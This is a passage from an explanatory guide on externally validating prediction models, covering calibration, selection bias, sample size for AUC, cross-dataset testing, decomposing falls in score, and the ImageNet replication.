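The written analysis should state the main performance measure, the subgroups, the exclusions, the treatment of missing values and any rival models. The choice of measure alone can determine which model performs better. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 100 datasets using six common measures. On 31% of the datasets, the better model depended on the measure.

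Testers should also decide in advance what to do with entries that a model cannot process, and report how many there are. *Predicting Collision Cross Sections with GRACE* (Suryanarayanan, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures well. The GRACE model predicts a molecule's collision cross section, which measures the effective size of its charged form as it drifts through a gas. The model needs the molecule's three-dimensional shape, and the software that generates shapes failed for 689 molecules. These had an average mass of 857 daltons, compared with 438 for the rest, so the reported scores provide little evidence of how well GRACE works on large, flexible molecules.

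If the testers find a bug after the first run, they can fix it and run the model again, but they should report both runs and explain what changed.

### What to report

The AUC measures ranking, which clinical researchers call discrimination, so calibration needs separate results. The simplest is the ratio of observed to expected deaths. If a model's predicted risks add up to 50 deaths and 70 patients die, the ratio is 1.4. A model can get the total right and still be wrong for most patients, for example by predicting too little risk for the sick and too much for the healthy. Riley and colleagues therefore ask for a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk, with a confidence interval, across the whole range of predictions. They note that many researchers do not report one.

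If people will act on the predictions, the report should also give results at the frozen threshold, including the share of positive cases the model catches and the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. A model can have a good AUC but be useless at that threshold, as happened when Chapagai and colleagues tested their chest X-ray network at Stanford.

Riley and colleagues recommend using net benefit to measure whether a model improves decisions. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. This implies they would accept nine unnecessary treatments to treat one sick person, so each false positive cancels one-ninth of a true positive. If a model flags 80 of the 100 sick people in a group of 1,000, along with 180 healthy ones, its net benefit is (80 − 180/9) / 1,000 = 0.06. Treating everyone would give (100 − 900/9) / 1,000 = 0, and so would treating no one. By this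 measure, an imperfectly calibrated model can still be useful.

Researchers also need the same results for important subgroups, such as ethnic groups, to check fairness. The BMJ guide refers them to TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, an update published later in 2024, covers models built with machine learning as well as regression.

### Recalibrating and refitting

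Poor calibration on outside data is common and often easy to repair. A standard method adjusts the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The testers estimate *a* and *b* from outside labels. Changing *a* raises or lowers all the predictions, while a value of *b* below 1 makes them less extreme. In the earlier example of a hospital where pneumonia was rarer, setting *a* to −2.4 and *b* to 1 corrects the prediction from 50% to 8%.

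The adjusted model is a different model, built partly with outside labels, so its score measures something different from the original model's score.

| Model tested | Use of outside labels | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Testing only | Performance at a new site with no local adjustment |
| Recalibrated, or with a new threshold | Setting a few numbers, then testing | Performance after a site has labelled some of its own cases |
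| Refitted | Training, then testing | Performance of a new model built with local data |

All three scores can be worth reporting, but only the first comes from externally validating the original model. A hospital that cannot label a few hundred cases before installing the model needs that score, however good the others are.

The second and third scores also require splitting the outside data again, by patient if patients have several entries. If the testers estimate *a* and *b* on the same patients they use to assess calibration, the average predicted risk will automatically match the observed rate. They can't detect this problem from the AUC, because recalibration with a positive *b* doesn't change the ranking.

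### How an external dataset stops being external

Developers can also use outside labels without fitting anything to them. If they try 12 versions of a model on an outside dataset and report the best, they have used its labels to choose the model. They also use the labels if they pick a random seed or decide when to stop training based on results from that dataset.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 12 models are equally good, with a true AUC of 0.80, and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.031. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 measured AUCs would be about 1.63 standard errors too high on average, or about 0.85. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models are tested on the same cases. With a correlation of 0.75, the excess would be half as large, or about 0.025.

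GRACE's evaluation shows how such a choice can affect a comparison. Suryanarayanan and colleagues tested it against two earlier models, GraphCCS and SigmaCCS, on four external datasets, after removing molecules that matched the training data. They had trained GRACE in 12 configurations, using three splits of their data and four ways of handling a molecule's possible shapes. Each earlier model had three configurations, one for each split. Their main table gives each model's best result on each external dataset, so GRACE's result was selected from four times as many configurations as either earlier model's.

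The paper calls the table a "best-configuration analysis" and explains that no validation data were available for choosing a configuration. It prints the results for every combination, so readers can make the comparison with one configuration fixed. The table below uses the version of GRACE with the lowest error on the internal random test set and the version of GraphCCS trained on the same split. The figures are average percentage errors, so lower is better.

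| External dataset | Measurements | GraphCCS | GRACE, fixed configuration | GRACE, best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,163 | 2.35 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.39 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| 3 | 298 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.80 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

GRACE beats GraphCCS on all four datasets with its best configurations, but on only two with the fixed one. The paper reports that GRACE had the lowest error in 11 of the 12 combinations of external dataset and training split, but this result depends on choosing the best way of handling shapes for each combination. If GRACE always uses a single shape, it has the lowest percentage error in nine. GRACE still seems to be the better model overall, but its lead is less consistent than it appears in the main table.

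Developers can choose among versions of a predictor using internal validation or an outside dataset reserved for that purpose, then test the chosen version on a different outside dataset. Researchers in domain generalisation, who look for training methods that work on new kinds of data, must also decide which data they may use to make such choices.

### What different mistakes cost

Roth compared clean and leaky workflows on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that selection can distort scores more than some better-known mistakes. The table gives the results for six mistakes, some of which Roth could test on only some of the datasets.

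| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the variables on all the data | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing the variables on all the data | −0.007 |
| Stopping training according to the test score | +0.008 |
| Selecting variables on all the data, when there are many variables per row | +0.018 |
| Replacing each category with its average label, calculated on all the data | +0.021 |
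| Choosing the best of 10 configurations by test score | +0.040 |

Scaling on all the data is harmless here because it reveals almost nothing about the test labels. Even when Roth cut the datasets to 50 rows, scaling this way added only 0.005 to the score. The mistakes that raised scores most all used test labels in some way.

Only part of the 0.040 is inflation, because the figure compares the best of 10 configurations with one picked at random, and the best is often a better model. Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of the gain in a dataset of typical size, about 1,900 rows, but only 16% at 5,000 rows and 8% at 100,000. The 90% estimate is uncertain because it relies on an experiment in which choosing the best of 10 random seeds added 0.045, while another experiment put the gain at 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. Using the smaller figures would lower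 the estimated share of noise.

Decision trees can memorise individual rows. When 5% of rows were duplicated across the split, their AUC rose by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression, and at 30% the difference was 0.064. The study did not test whether neural networks memorise duplicates. It also does not cover images or text, so its ranking of mistakes may not hold for an X-ray classifier or a prompt filter.

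### Predicting preterm birth from blood

Medical studies of gene activity are especially prone to misleading scores because they often measure thousands of genes in a few hundred people. A 2016 study of pregnant women in Calgary reported that the activity of eight genes in their blood could predict spontaneous preterm birth. When adjusted for two items of medical history, the model correctly identified 65% of the women who gave birth early and 88% of those who did not.

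Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) re-examined this result in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*. They first analysed spare tubes of blood from the same cohort. They could measure only five of the eight genes well enough to use, and could not replicate the original findings.

Hornaday and colleagues then returned to the original gene data, from 165 women, and trained five kinds of model. To avoid leakage, they selected the genes again within each training portion of a ten-fold cross-validation. They also tested the models on 98 women in Detroit. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.99 on its training data, 0.54 on the held-out Calgary women and 0.50 in Detroit. The other four models performed similarly.

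They attribute the collapse mainly to overfitting, made worse by noisy data. The internal test score of 0.54 makes this diagnosis possible because it shows that the model hardly worked even in Calgary. From the training score of 0.99 and the Detroit score of 0.50 alone, a reader might have concluded that the model worked in Calgary but failed to transfer to Detroit. A report on an external test should therefore include the internal held-out score and never substitute the training score for it.

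### How many cases are enough

A common formula for the standard error of an AUC comes from a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. For an AUC of *A*, measured on *n*₁ positive and *n*₀ negative cases,

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one positive case scores above two negative ones.

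For an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. With 100 cases in each class,

SE² = [ 0.16 + 99 × 0.027 + 99 × 0.071 ] / 10,000 ≈ 0.00098

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.06.

| Positive cases | Negative cases | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
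| 20 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

With 20 cases per class, the margin is 0.14, and the test can barely distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one. Adding 1,980 negative cases hardly helps (last row), because the 20 positive cases limit the precision. The total size of a dataset can therefore be misleading when one class is rare. Estimates for subgroups are also less precise. If a fifth of the patients in a test with 100 cases per class belong to one ethnic group, the AUC for that group will have a margin of about 0.14.

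In the preterm-birth study, the Detroit data included 34 preterm births and 64 births at term. By the same formula, the AUC of 0.50 has an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.62, which rules out a strong predictor but not a weak one.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise calculating the sample size before the test, aiming for a 95% confidence interval for the AUC no more than 0.1 wide. Their formula is closely related to Hanley and McNeil's, and the two give the same answer when the classes are equal in size. For an expected AUC of 0.80, that is about 150 cases in each class. An older rule of thumb is to have at least 100 positive and 100 negative cases. Riley and colleagues accept it as a starting point but object that the number needed also depends on the model and the setting.

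Calibration curves need more data, and the usual rule of thumb is 200 cases in each class. To show why, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the curves, so a single test of this size could easily have made the model look badly calibrated.

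These formulas assume independent cases, but ten X-rays of one patient are not ten independent cases. If the patient has an unusual chest that confuses the model, it may get all ten wrong. For a score that averages over entries, such as accuracy, the effective number of entries is approximately

*n* / [ 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* ]

where *n* is the number of entries, *m* is the number per patient and *r* is the correlation between the model's results on two entries from the same patient. With 1,000 images, ten per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180. If the images of each patient always gave the same result, it would be 100, the number of patients.

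For other scores, including the AUC, testers can draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the images of each patient drawn, and recalculate the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate interval.

Two other kinds of interval can mislead. Papers often report a score with its standard deviation over several training runs, as Suryanarayanan and colleagues do with five random seeds. This measures how much the score varies between training runs, but omits the uncertainty from testing on only 20 or 49 measurements. Intervals for internal scores are often too narrow. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals calculated in the usual way from cross-validation contained the score on a large held-out sample only 55% of the time. The models tested on different portions of the data share training data, so their scores are not independent. Coverage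 rose to about 87% when the intervals used the standard deviation of the portions' scores without dividing it by the square root of the number of portions.

### Testing every dataset against every other

A single outside dataset may be unusually easy or hard. When several datasets are available, an alternative to leave-one-dataset-out testing is to train a separate model on each dataset and test every model on all of them. This produces a matrix of scores, with a row for each training dataset (source) and a column for each test dataset (target). The diagonal holds the internal scores.

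Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Community Drug Response Prediction Models*, built such matrices for six models that predict how strongly a drug inhibits the growth of a cancer cell line. Five were neural networks and one was based on decision trees. The five datasets ranged from gCSI, with 16 drugs and 4,941 measurements, to CTRPv2, with 494 drugs and 286,665 measurements. The group trained every model ten times on each source dataset, using different random splits, and averaged the results.

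The scores are R², which is calculated by dividing the model's squared error by the squared error of always predicting the target's average, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 1 means the model's predictions are perfect, 0 means they are as accurate as always predicting the average, and a negative score means they are less accurate than that.

Models scored substantially lower outside their source dataset. UNO, one of the neural networks, scored 0.841 within CTRPv2 but 0.631 when trained on CTRPv2 and tested on CCLE. Even that was one of the better cross-dataset results. Many entries in the matrices were negative, and models trained on the two smallest datasets, gCSI and CCLE, mostly scored below or close to zero on other datasets. These low scores would have been hard to predict from results within a dataset, as UNO scored 0.774 within gCSI and 0.796 within CCLE.

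A matrix allows two comparisons that a single external test does not. Each column holds the test data constant, so it shows which source works best for a given target. CTRPv2 was generally the best source, probably because it was the largest and most varied. The column also contains the target's own internal score, which shows how well a model does when trained on data from the target itself. When trained on CTRPv2, UNO scored 0.631 on CCLE, which was 0.210 below its score within CTRPv2 but only 0.165 below the 0.796 it reached when trained on CCLE. Comparisons along a row are less clear because some targets are harder than others.

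Partin and colleagues also divide each outside score by the internal score for the same source. For UNO, the ratio is 0.631 / 0.841, or 0.75. This ratio helps identify models that score well only within their source dataset. HiDRA scored 0.722 within the GDSCv1 dataset, but its ratios for the other four target datasets averaged 0.088.

However, a weak model can still have a high ratio. A model that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 keeps 90% of its score, while one that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 keeps 75%, yet the second is far more accurate on both datasets. This happened with tCNNS, which had the lowest average internal score of the six (0.632) and a relatively high ratio. The ratio is also misleading when both scores are negative, since dividing one negative number by another gives a positive result. The problem is worse with AUC, because a model that guesses on both datasets scores 0.5 on each, and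 the resulting ratio of 1 looks like perfect transfer. Papers should therefore report outside scores first, with the ratio as a supplement.

The matrix does not by itself remove overlap. Partin and colleagues warn that their random splits may inflate the internal scores, because the same drugs and cell lines can appear in both training and test data. Cell lines probably recur between datasets too. The benchmark has gene-activity data for 1,007 cell lines. If these include all 720 lines in CTRPv2 and all 411 in CCLE, the two datasets must share at least 124. UNO's 0.631 is therefore a score on separately collected measurements, and a claim about new cell lines would need a score for only the lines that CTRPv2 lacks.

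## Explaining a fall in score on outside data

Predictors usually score lower on outside data than on data held back from their own dataset, but the size of the fall varies widely. Two reviews measured the fall for deep-learning models that read medical images. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external scores for 86 algorithms published between 2015 and early 2021, and 70 of them (81%) did worse on outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022) reports an average fall of 6% in 77 studies from 2015 to 2019, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a fall of 44%.

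The true average fall may be larger. In 78% of the studies that Kelly and colleagues compared, performance fell by 10% or less, and they suspect that some researchers left worse results unpublished. Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with a larger fall. Developers therefore can't predict an outside score by subtracting a standard amount from the internal one.

Some newer reviews have found hardly any falls in score because few developers test their models on outside data. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found independent external validation in only one of 26 studies. In that study, the AUC fell from 0.746 to 0.590 in one outside cohort and to 0.523 in another, which is little better than guessing.

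### Why pooled scores can hide a fall

Other recent reviews seem to show that models do about as well on outside data, or better. They average the AUCs from many studies separately for internal and external tests. The table gives results from *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) and *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

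| Condition | Pooled internal AUC | Pooled external AUC | Size of external pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4 studies |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0.839 | 0.830 | 13 models |
| Fractures that heal slowly or not at all | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 models |

The average internal and external AUCs can't measure the fall because they cover different models. Suppose three models have internal AUCs of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.75, and only the first is tested on outside data, where it scores 0.82. The average internal AUC is 0.80 and the average external AUC is 0.82, which looks like a small gain, but the AUC of the only model with both scores fell by 0.08.

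The fracture review put each of its 97 models into one group: 56 had only a score on their own training data, 28 had an internal validation and 13 had an external one. Its internal and external averages therefore come from separate sets of models. The internal average also has a very wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.41 to 0.90. In the colitis review, only six of 30 studies did both internal and external validation. Bu and colleagues think their external average may be high because the four studies it came from predicted easier outcomes, or because unfavourable results went unpublished. They rated all four studies at high risk of bias.

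To measure the fall, reviewers need to subtract each model's external score from its internal score and then summarise the differences, as the radiology reviews did. Wang and colleagues decided not to pool AUCs because the studies they reviewed defined the task and the outcome too differently.

### Causes and checks

Before looking for a cause, testers should check that the fall is larger than chance would produce. An AUC of 0.80 measured on 100 positive and 100 negative cases has a standard error of 0.031. The difference between two such AUCs from separate samples has a standard error of √2 × 0.031, or about 0.044, so a fall of less than about 0.09 could be due to chance.

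Larger falls have five common causes.

| Cause | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost leakage | Shared entries or entities raised the internal score, and the outside data lack them | Repeat the internal test with a clean split |
| Overfitting | The model learned accidents of the development data, or its developers chose it for its test score | Score it on unused cases from the original source |
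| Harder case mix | The outside dataset has more of the cases that the model finds difficult | Reweight the internal results to the outside mix |
| Changed relation | Similar inputs go with different labels | Compare scores on matching cases, or refit the model on outside data and compare the two versions |
| Different measurement or labelling | The outside staff used other equipment or another definition | Measure or label the same cases both ways |

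The first two causes make the internal score too high, while the others reflect real differences between the datasets. It makes sense to check the internal score first, because if it is wrong, the measured size of the fall is wrong too.

Overfitting causes a fall in score on outside data mainly when developers report the training score, or when they have used the test set so often that they have tuned the model to it. If they used a sound held-out test, ordinary overfitting will already have lowered the internal score, as it did in the preterm-birth study.

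When a predictor relies on a shortcut, its score usually falls on outside data because the relation between part of the input and the label has changed. For example, a marker on an X-ray may be correlated with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, even though the disease looks the same at both.

To check the labels, testers can ask one panel of experts to label a sample from each dataset without knowing which it came from. If the model's score falls much less when judged against the panel's labels, the original labels explain part of the fall. To check the effect of equipment, testers can scan the same patients on both machines and compare the model's predictions. They can also train a model on the outside data for comparison, as in the drug-response matrix. If it does no better on outside cases than the original model, those cases may be hard to predict, or their labels may be noisy.

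### How different are the outside cases?

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015), Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues propose measuring how much the development and validation samples differ before interpreting the score. Their main tool is a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts which sample a patient came from, using the original predictor's inputs and the outcome. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the samples are hard to tell apart, and the external test mostly measures reproducibility. If the AUC is high, the test is better evidence about transportability.

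They illustrate this with a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, fitted to 1,295 primary-care patients, of whom 22% had a clot.

| Outside sample | Setting | Patients with a clot | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary care | 16% | 0.56 |
| 2 | Primary care | 13% | 0.71 |
| 3 | Secondary care | 23% | 0.68 |

Comparing one characteristic at a time could have been misleading. Sample 3 had almost the same share of patients with clots as the original group but differed in other ways, while sample 1 had a smaller share but was otherwise very similar. If a model's score fell sharply in a sample like sample 1, the recorded case mix could not explain much of the fall, and testers would need to look at the other causes. This model performed adequately in all three samples.

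A model's score does not always fall when it is tested on patients who differ from those it was trained on. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) tested a model for patients with bleeding around the brain, holding out one group of patients at a time. The membership AUC was 0.69 for a group from Leeds and at least 0.70 for the other 12, yet the model still ranked patients in those 12 groups satisfactorily. Calibration varied far more. It was excellent in several groups, but in one the model overestimated the odds of the outcome about fourfold. Testing the model on only one group could therefore have given a very different impression of it, depending on the group chosen.

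Debray and colleagues also compare the spread of predicted risks, because a narrower spread lowers the AUC even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of disease and the other half have a 50% risk. A model that predicts each patient's risk correctly has an AUC of 0.74. At a second hospital, the two halves have risks of 20% and 40%. The average risk is still 30% and the model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.62.

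These figures come from the predicted risks alone. If patient *i* has a risk of pᵢ and patient *j* has a risk of pⱼ, the chance that *i* has the disease and *j* does not is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ). The AUC to expect if all the predictions are correct is therefore

expected AUC = [ Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over pairs where pᵢ > pⱼ, plus half the same sum where pᵢ = pⱼ ] / [ Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all pairs ]

where each pair of patients counts in both orders. Researchers call this the model-based c statistic. By calculating it for the outside patients, they can estimate how much of a fall comes from the case mix. A talk hosted by OHDSI (2021), a network of health-data researchers, reports the results for 158 external tests of models that predict outcomes in heart and circulatory disease. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, later published the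 study.

| | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| In the development data | 0.76 |
| Expected for the outside patients if the predictions were correct | 0.68 |
| Observed for the outside patients | 0.64 |

The median score fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Subtracting the medians attributes 0.08 of this fall to a narrower range of patients and 0.04 to poorer predictions. The split is approximate because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. A reader who saw only the total fall would have blamed the models for much more of it.

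### Dividing a fall into two parts

Accuracy is easier to break down by type of case than AUC, because a dataset's overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each type, weighted by how common that type is. Testers could sort cases into easy and hard using something recorded in both datasets, such as disease stage.

| | Share of inside cases | Accuracy inside | Share of outside cases | Accuracy outside |
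|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.95 | 40% | 0.90 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.65 | 60% | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 | 100% | 0.72 |

The total fall is 0.17. To find out how much of it comes from the case mix, the testers keep the inside accuracies and apply the outside shares:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.77

The score would therefore have fallen from 0.89 to 0.77 even if the model had done as well as before on each kind of case. This drop of 0.12 is the effect of case mix. The remaining drop of 0.05, from 0.77 to 0.72, is the effect of a changed relation, because the model now does worse on cases of the same kind.

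In general, let *p* and *q* be the shares of each group inside and outside, and let *a* and *b* be the model's accuracies there. Then

fall = Σ (p − q) × a + Σ q × (a − b)

where the first sum is the case-mix part and the second is the changed-relation part.

The same breakdown can include leakage. Suppose the developers first split their data by image and reported an accuracy of 0.94, then split by patient and got 0.89. The fall from the published score to the outside score is then 0.22, made up of 0.05 from the change of split, 0.12 from case mix and 0.05 from a changed relation. Without the internal test split by patient, the testers would have attributed the 0.05 from the change of split to a difference between the datasets.

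The result can depend on the order of the steps. In the table, accuracy falls by 0.05 in both groups, so the order makes no difference. If accuracy on the hard cases had instead fallen to 0.50, the outside score would be 0.66 and the total fall 0.23. Changing the mix first would then attribute 0.12 of the fall to case mix and 0.11 to the relation, while changing the accuracies first would attribute 0.16 and 0.07. Both splits are correct, so testers should say which order they used.

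### Comparing only the cases that both datasets contain

Real cases differ in many ways at once, and some kinds may occur in only one of the datasets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a model's performance on two datasets can't be compared for a kind of case that one of them lacks. They therefore compare performance on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to cases that are common in both datasets.

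Let *P* be the inside distribution, *Q* the outside one and *S* the shared one. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on cases with input *x* inside, and R_Q(x) the same outside. The rise in error has three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part is large if the shared cases are harder than the typical inside case. The second measures the effect of changing only the relation between inputs and labels, with the cases held fixed. The third is large if the model does badly on cases that are common outside but rare or absent inside.

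The shared distribution has a density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs inside and outside. Nobody needs to estimate these densities directly:

1. Record the model's error on held-out inside cases and on outside cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell from the inputs which dataset each case came from.
3. Weight each inside case by its predicted probability of coming from outside, and each outside case by its probability of coming from inside.
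4. Calculate the weighted average error for each dataset, then subtract to get the three parts.

Step 3 assumes the same number of cases from each dataset; Cai and colleagues give a correction for unequal numbers. The weights are larger for cases that the classifier cannot easily assign to one dataset, since these could have come from either.

In the easy-and-hard example, an easy case has a probability of 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or one-third, of coming from outside, and a hard case has a probability of 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6), or three-quarters. After weighting, both the inside and outside cases are 64% easy and 36% hard.

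| Step | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Inside cases | 0.890 | |
| Shared cases, inside results | 0.842 | 0.048 |
| Shared cases, outside results | 0.792 | 0.050 |
| Outside cases | 0.720 | 0.072 |

The changed relation again accounts for 0.05 of the fall. The other two parts still add up to 0.12, now split between the step from inside to shared cases and the step from shared to outside cases. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between these two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

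Two experiments on census data tested one method of explaining a fall in score. Both used models that predict whether a person has a job, trained on samples with too many people aged 25 or under and then tested on the general population. The first sample contained nobody older. The method attributed most of the fall to unfamiliar cases, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The second sample did contain older people, but too few. The method attributed more of this fall to harder cases that both datasets shared, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

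In a third experiment, a model trained in West Virginia predicted employment correctly for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the fall to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. When they added it to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An apparent change in the relation can therefore mean that a variable is missing, and recording that variable may be cheaper than collecting enough labelled data to train a new model.

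The method can also show why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues applied it to a satellite image classifier trained to make its internal features look the same for old and new images. The training reduced the part of the fall in score due to differences in the features, but the relation between features and labels became less stable, and the network did no better overall than an ordinary one.

De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a similar weighting for AUC in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, to separate the effect of case mix from that of a model's failure to generalise. Averaging the groups' AUCs would not work, because many of the pairs used to calculate an overall AUC have one member in each group.

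### When the division fails

Testers cannot divide the fall for kinds of case that occur in only one dataset. If the inside test included only adults and 30% of the outside patients are children, there is no inside accuracy for children to reweight. Testers can divide the fall for adults and report the children's score separately, but they cannot tell whether the model fails on children because children are harder or because the relation differs at the second hospital.

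Images often make hospitals look as if they had no patients in common, even when their patients are comparable. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network could identify the hospital in over 99.9% of the chest X-rays. A classifier that accurate would give almost every case a weight near zero. Testers can avoid this by describing cases with a few meaningful variables, such as age and severity, instead of pixels. The method of Cai and colleagues allows this, but any effect of the scanner then counts as a changed relation.

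Groups can also be too broad. If the hard cases at the second hospital are harder than those at the first, the lower accuracy will look like the result of a changed relation when it is due to case mix. The 0.05 in the example is therefore the part of the fall that the recorded variables do not explain, and better records might shrink it. The opposite mistake is to define a hard case as one that the model gets wrong. Accuracy within each group is then fixed at 0 or 1, so the whole fall will appear to be due to case mix.

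Small groups make the result imprecise. If the inside test had only 20 hard cases, the accuracy of 0.65 on them would have a standard error of 0.107. Hard cases make up 60% of the outside mix, so this alone would give the reweighted score of 0.77 a standard error of about 0.064. That is larger than the 0.05 attributed to the changed relation.

### The ImageNet replication

One of the best-studied falls shows how hard it can be to match two datasets on difficulty. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

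Chance could not explain the fall, because a test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. There was also little sign of a more worrying cause, that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. In that case later models should have lost more, since their developers had had more opportunity to tune them, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. One of the newest ImageNet models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 additional points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

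Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked at least ten paid annotators to judge each image and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it showed the named object. They used the selection frequencies to build three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
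|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The selection method alone therefore moved the average by about 14 points. The first row was puzzling because the original images had an average frequency of 0.71, so the matched images should have been about as easy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the fall to the way the new images were matched to the original ones. With so few annotators, the measured selection frequency is noisy, so the best estimate of an image's true frequency also depends on which dataset the image came from. Suppose that clear images have a true frequency of 0.9 and unclear ones 0.6. The original dataset, which its creators had already filtered, is 90% clear, while the pool of new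 candidates is 50% clear. If eight out of ten annotators select an image from each, Bayes' rule gives an expected true frequency of 0.88 for the original image but only 0.78 for the new one, which is more likely to be an unclear image selected unusually often by chance. Matching on the measured frequency therefore makes the new test set harder than the original.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the matched ones 80.7%. Their annotators were more generous overall than the earlier ones, probably because the team had screened them for reliability, but the earlier annotators' data also showed the bias. When the team matched images using half of the earlier judgements, that half overestimated the frequency found by the other half by 2 to 3 points.

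They then estimated how accurate the models would have been on new images with the same true frequencies as the old ones. This adjustment explained 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point fall in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained.

The two papers agree that the models are sensitive to small differences in difficulty, but differ on what the other results mean. After the correction, each additional point on the old test set corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09, so there was no longer clear evidence that better models lose less. Later models still did not lose more, so the correction does not show that tuning caused the fall. But tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which Recht and colleagues had already acknowledged. The remaining fall of 3.6 points could partly reflect this inflation, as well as real differences between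 the images and sources of noise that the correction omitted.

The same bias arises when reweighting by any noisy measure of difficulty, such as one doctor's rating of severity. It often leads people to blame too much of a fall on a changed relation. When Engstrom and colleagues reweighted by the new frequencies without correcting for noise, 5.7 points remained unexplained, compared with 3.6 with the correction. Repeating the measurement on some of the cases shows how noisy it is.

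### What the score reveals about leakage

A score can fall on outside data for reasons other than leakage. In the ImageNet replication, most of the fall came from how the new images were chosen. A better way to test for leakage is to change the overlap between training and test data while keeping everything else the same, as Ghosh and colleagues did with cell images.

A stable score does not rule leakage out either, because an easier case mix can cancel the loss. In the earlier example, a split by image had inflated the internal accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94. If 95% of the outside cases were easy and the relation had not changed, the outside accuracy would be

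0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.935

A reader would see almost no fall from the published 0.94 and might conclude that the internal test had been sound.

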